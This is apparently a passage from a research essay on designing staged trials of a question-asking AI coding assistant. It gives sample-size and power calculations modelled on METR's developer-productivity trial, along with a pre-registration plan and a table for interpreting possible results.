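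Three identical runs by Bao and colleagues differed by up to 6.1 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If coding assistants vary as much, five copies per method can reliably detect only a lead of about 6 points or more. Detecting a 3-point lead would take about 23 copies per method, however many test problems the researchers used.

In stage two, each programmer reproduces two programs, one with each assistant. She can run the programs but can't see their source code. Four groups of 30 programmers cover every order of assistants and programs. Time spent on questions counts toward the time limit. Suppose 50% succeed with the single-turn assistant and 65% with the other, and a person's two results have a correlation of 0.3. This crossover design then needs 117 people to detect the difference reliably, while a study that gives each person only one assistant needs about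 330.

Because of possible carryover, the researchers also report the first task on its own. With 60 people per arm, that comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. If the true lead is 15 points, the stopping rule mistakenly ends the programme about 3% of the time. If there is no lead, the rule lets the programme continue about 18% of the time.

Stage three is the field trial with two masked assistants. Before the issues are assigned, raters judge half of them to be vague. Developers earn an hourly wage, as in METR's trial. Becker and colleagues considered paying bonuses for completed issues, but thought bonuses could lead developers to split issues into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

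If developers really take 10% longer on vague issues with the single-turn assistant, the halfway check ends the trial by mistake about 2% of the time. If the assistants are equally good, the check ends the trial about half the time, which saves the cost of the second half. Because the researchers use this check only to stop the trial, not to declare a difference, it doesn't raise the risk of a false positive.

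*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for experiments that measure how AI affects people's performance. It recommends choosing the unit of assignment according to how effects could spread between arms. Carryover is a reason to assign each developer to a single arm, but this programme assigns individual issues because that takes far fewer people. The programme leaves the full test of premise 5 to a longer trial, which is worth running only if this one finds a gain.

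### How many issues the field trial needs

The 95% interval that METR reports for the slowdown in its first trial, +2% to +39%, runs from $\ln 1.02 = 0.020$ to $\ln 1.39 = 0.329$ in log time. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is

$$\frac{0.329 - 0.020}{3.92} \approx 0.079$$

The published ends of the interval are rounded to whole percentages, so the standard error could be anywhere from 0.077 to 0.081. This would change the sample sizes below by up to 6%.

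A trial has 80% power if it produces a significant result four times in five when the difference is real. For this, the true difference in log time, $\delta$, has to be 2.80 standard errors. A result needs 1.96 of these to be significant at the 5% level, and the other 0.84 ensures that 80% of results get that far. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of issues, the required number is

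$$N = 246\left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.079}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The last column of this table uses a stricter threshold, discussed below.

| Extra time with the slower assistant (%) | $\delta$ | Issues needed, 5% threshold | Developers, at METR's 15.4 issues each | Issues needed, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.182 | 360 | 24 | 610 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 1,330 | 86 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 5,060 | 329 | 8,580 |

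Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of issues needed. Detecting a 10% reduction in time takes about 1,080 issues, somewhat fewer than detecting a 10% increase, because the reduction is a larger change in log time.

The numbers are large because the time an issue takes is hard to predict. METR's standard error implies that about one issue in three took either more than 1.85 times or less than 0.54 times as long as the regression predicted. Issues in that trial averaged two hours, so 1,330 of them would cost about $400,000 at METR's original rate of $150 an hour, and 5,060 would cost about $1.5 million.

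This calculation assumes that times will vary as much in a trial of two assistants as they did when AI was compared with no AI. After the first few hundred issues, the researchers can check this by measuring the spread of times in both arms combined, without looking at which assistant was faster. If the spread is wider than assumed, they can enlarge the trial.

The researchers should make the trial large enough to detect a smaller gain than the one they found in the laboratory. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that effects in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large when other researchers repeat a study. If a 10% difference in the laboratory shrinks to 5% in the field, a trial with 1,330 issues will probably miss it.

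### Why extra issues can't replace extra developers

When each developer uses both assistants, differences in speed largely cancel out, as in a crossover. But an assistant may help one developer more than another, and that variation doesn't cancel. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of log time that forecasts leave unexplained, and $\omega$ the standard deviation of the effect between developers. With $N$ issues spread evenly over $J$ developers, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

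$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\omega^2}{J}$$

Adding issues reduces only the first term. Suppose $\omega$ is 0.1, meaning the effect for a typical developer differs from the average by about 10%. If 86 developers share the 1,330 issues, the trial has 76% power to detect a 10% difference, but power falls to 62% if 16 developers do about 83 issues each.

Uneven workloads make this worse. Developers in METR's trial completed between 2 and 28 issues each, and the five busiest did 46% of the total. For the second term in the formula, those 16 developers count as only about 14. Asking each developer to complete 15 issues avoids this loss.

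In the revised version of their paper, Becker and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in several ways. Standard errors clustered by developer gave intervals similar to those from the main method. A two-stage bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of developers and then a random set of their issues, gave somewhat wider ones. They note that clustering may not be required when researchers assign issues individually and haven't drawn the developers at random. Clustering is appropriate if the researchers treat the developers as a random sample of a larger population. The new trial is meant to support a claim about developers in general, so it should use the wider intervals.

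Clustering increases the number of issues a trial needs much more when each developer uses only one assistant. If a developer's issues have a correlation of 0.1 after adjustment for forecasts, assigning whole developers with 15 issues each requires about 2.4 times as many issues as if the issues were uncorrelated. The true increase may be smaller, because Becker and colleagues found that the developer's identity explained little of the variation left after accounting for forecasts.

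### Getting by with fewer issues

The figure of 1,330 issues already accounts for METR's adjustment for forecasts. Without that adjustment, the trial would need about 2,100 issues, if the correlation of about 0.6 between forecasts and actual times also holds in log time. Forecasting takes developers a few minutes per issue. A less obvious drawback is that a developer who thinks through an issue to estimate its length may notice a missing detail and put it in her first request, leaving the assistant less to ask.

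The researchers could also use pairing, matching two similar issues from one developer and randomly deciding which assistant gets which. If the times in a pair still have a correlation of 0.2 after adjustment for forecasts, the trial needs 20% fewer issues, or about 1,060. This may be optimistic, since developers' identities added little to the forecasts. Pairing also weakens masking, because a developer who recognizes the first assistant by its questions knows which one will handle the second issue. It also requires long lists of issues. METR started with a related method, assigning issues in balanced blocks, but stopped after 25 issues because developers' lists were too short.

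Oversampling vague requests reduces the number of issues needed the most when the main question is the effect on those requests. Suppose a fifth of developers' issues are vague and the single-turn assistant takes 10% longer on them. A representative sample of 3,000 issues includes 600 vague ones, which gives 46% power to detect the difference. If the sample instead includes 1,500 vague issues, power rises to 83%. A representative sample would need 7,500 issues to include that many vague ones.

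The main drawback, besides a less precise overall average, is having to search for vague issues. Each developer has to list about 38 eligible issues to supply seven or eight vague ones. At two hours per issue, that is nearly two weeks of full-time work.

Half the issues in the illustrative trial are vague, and the trial uses forecasts but no pairs. Its 1,500 vague issues allow for some losses. METR's first trial lost 13% of its issues because developers dropped or didn't finish them. Losing the same share here would reduce power from 83% to about 78%.

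Recruitment may be harder than the statistics. METR received 51 expressions of interest and ended up with 16 developers, so at that rate a trial with 200 developers would need about 640 expressions of interest. Paying the developers for 6,000 hours of work would cost $900,000 at $150 an hour or $300,000 at $50, and METR's experience suggests that the lower rate makes selection bias worse. A group that can't afford this could use 360 vague issues and accept that it will reliably detect only differences of 20% or more.

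### A short pre-registration

A pre-registration is a public, dated plan that researchers file before they collect data. It stops them from choosing the outcome or analysis that happens to favour their assistant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, notes that studies of AI's effect on people lack reporting standards. It points to those of other fields, including SPIRIT for the protocol of a clinical trial, CONSORT for its results, ICH E9 for statistical questions such as missing data, and the American Economic Association's trial registry. *Principles and Guidelines* is more specific to AI, but nobody has tested whether following it improves research.

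For the field trial, the plan could read as follows:

1. Target effect: the average percentage difference in working time on vague issues between the collaboratively trained assistant and the same base model given equal single-turn training, for experienced open-source developers working on their own projects for six weeks.
2. Main outcome: the developer's active time from starting an issue until a reviewer accepts the code, including time spent reading and answering questions. All other outcomes are secondary.
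3. Models: five frozen copies of each assistant, with fixed prompts, tools and settings. The software picks one copy at random for each issue and uses it until the issue is closed.
4. Exclusions: issues on which the developer never sends the assistant a message. If a developer uses another AI tool, her issues stay in the arms to which the software assigned them.
5. Abandoned issues: the main analysis treats the time already spent as a minimum, because finishing would have taken longer. Two further analyses assume that abandoned issues would have taken twice their forecast with one assistant and exactly their forecast with the other, and then the reverse. If these disagree about which assistant is faster, the result counts as inconclusive.
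6. Vague requests: one test of whether the effect is larger on vague issues than on clear ones, using ratings made before assignment.
7. Strength of evidence: a p-value below 0.005 counts as strong evidence, and one between 0.005 and 0.05 as suggestive.
8. Checking: someone outside the team confirms the date of the plan and reruns the analysis.

The fourth rule is stricter than METR's. Becker and colleagues excluded all the work of three developers, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating. In a masked trial, a developer might switch to another tool because the assigned assistant asks too many questions, so excluding her would hide a real disadvantage of that assistant.

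For the sixth item, let $C_i$ be 1 if issue $i$ gets the collaboratively trained assistant and $V_i$ be 1 if the issue is vague. With $F_i$ again as the forecast, the researchers fit the model that Becker and colleagues used for subgroups:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta_1 C_i + \beta_2 V_i + \beta_3 (C_i \times V_i) + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the coefficient on the forecast, as in METR's regression. The effect on clear issues is $\beta_1$, the effect on vague ones is $\beta_1 + \beta_3$, and the test is whether $\beta_3$ is negative. Comparing two effects takes more data than estimating one. If the single-turn assistant takes 10% longer than the other assistant on vague issues and the same time on clear ones, this trial has only about 56% power to detect the difference in effects. Failing to find a difference would therefore be weak evidence that vagueness doesn't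 matter.

The threshold of 0.005 comes from *Principles and Guidelines*, which recommends it for new claims about AI's effects because false positives could mislead a young field. It is a demanding threshold, and if the true difference on vague issues is 10%, this trial has a 54% chance of meeting it.

The earlier stages help protect against a false claim if the assistant gives people no benefit at all. It then has an 18% chance of passing the laboratory stage and, if it passes, a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain in the field, or about 0.45% overall. But if the assistant helps in the laboratory and not in ordinary work, it correctly passes the laboratory stage, and only the field trial's threshold guards against a false claim. Keeping the label "suggestive" for weaker results seems sensible, especially as another group could repeat the trial.

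### What different results would mean

"No field gain" needs a careful definition, because even if the trial finds no difference on vague issues, its interval will run from about 6% less time to 7% more. A 10% difference would then be unlikely, but a 5% one would still be possible. The programme will also miss any assistant that does badly in simulation but well with people, because testing would stop at stage one.

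In the table, a simulated gain means a lead with unfamiliar simulators unless stated otherwise. The records of questions, answers and reviews help show which premise holds when several would produce the same result.

| Simulated gain | Laboratory gain | Field gain | Premise in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with the training simulator | Not tested | Not tested | 2: the assistant learned to collaborate |
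| Yes | No, because people ignored questions or couldn't answer them | Not tested | 1: simulated developers respond as real ones do |
| Yes | No, because people answered but ran out of time | Not tested | 4: the gain exceeds the time spent on questions |
| Yes | Yes | No, because questions took as long as they saved | 4, for developers with other work to do |
| Yes | Yes | No, because reviewers rejected code that passed its tests | 3: passing tests stands for what programmers want |
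| Yes | Yes | Yes at first, but it fades within weeks | 5: the gain lasts |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, about equally on vague and clear issues | None, though something other than questions may explain the gain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly on vague issues | None |
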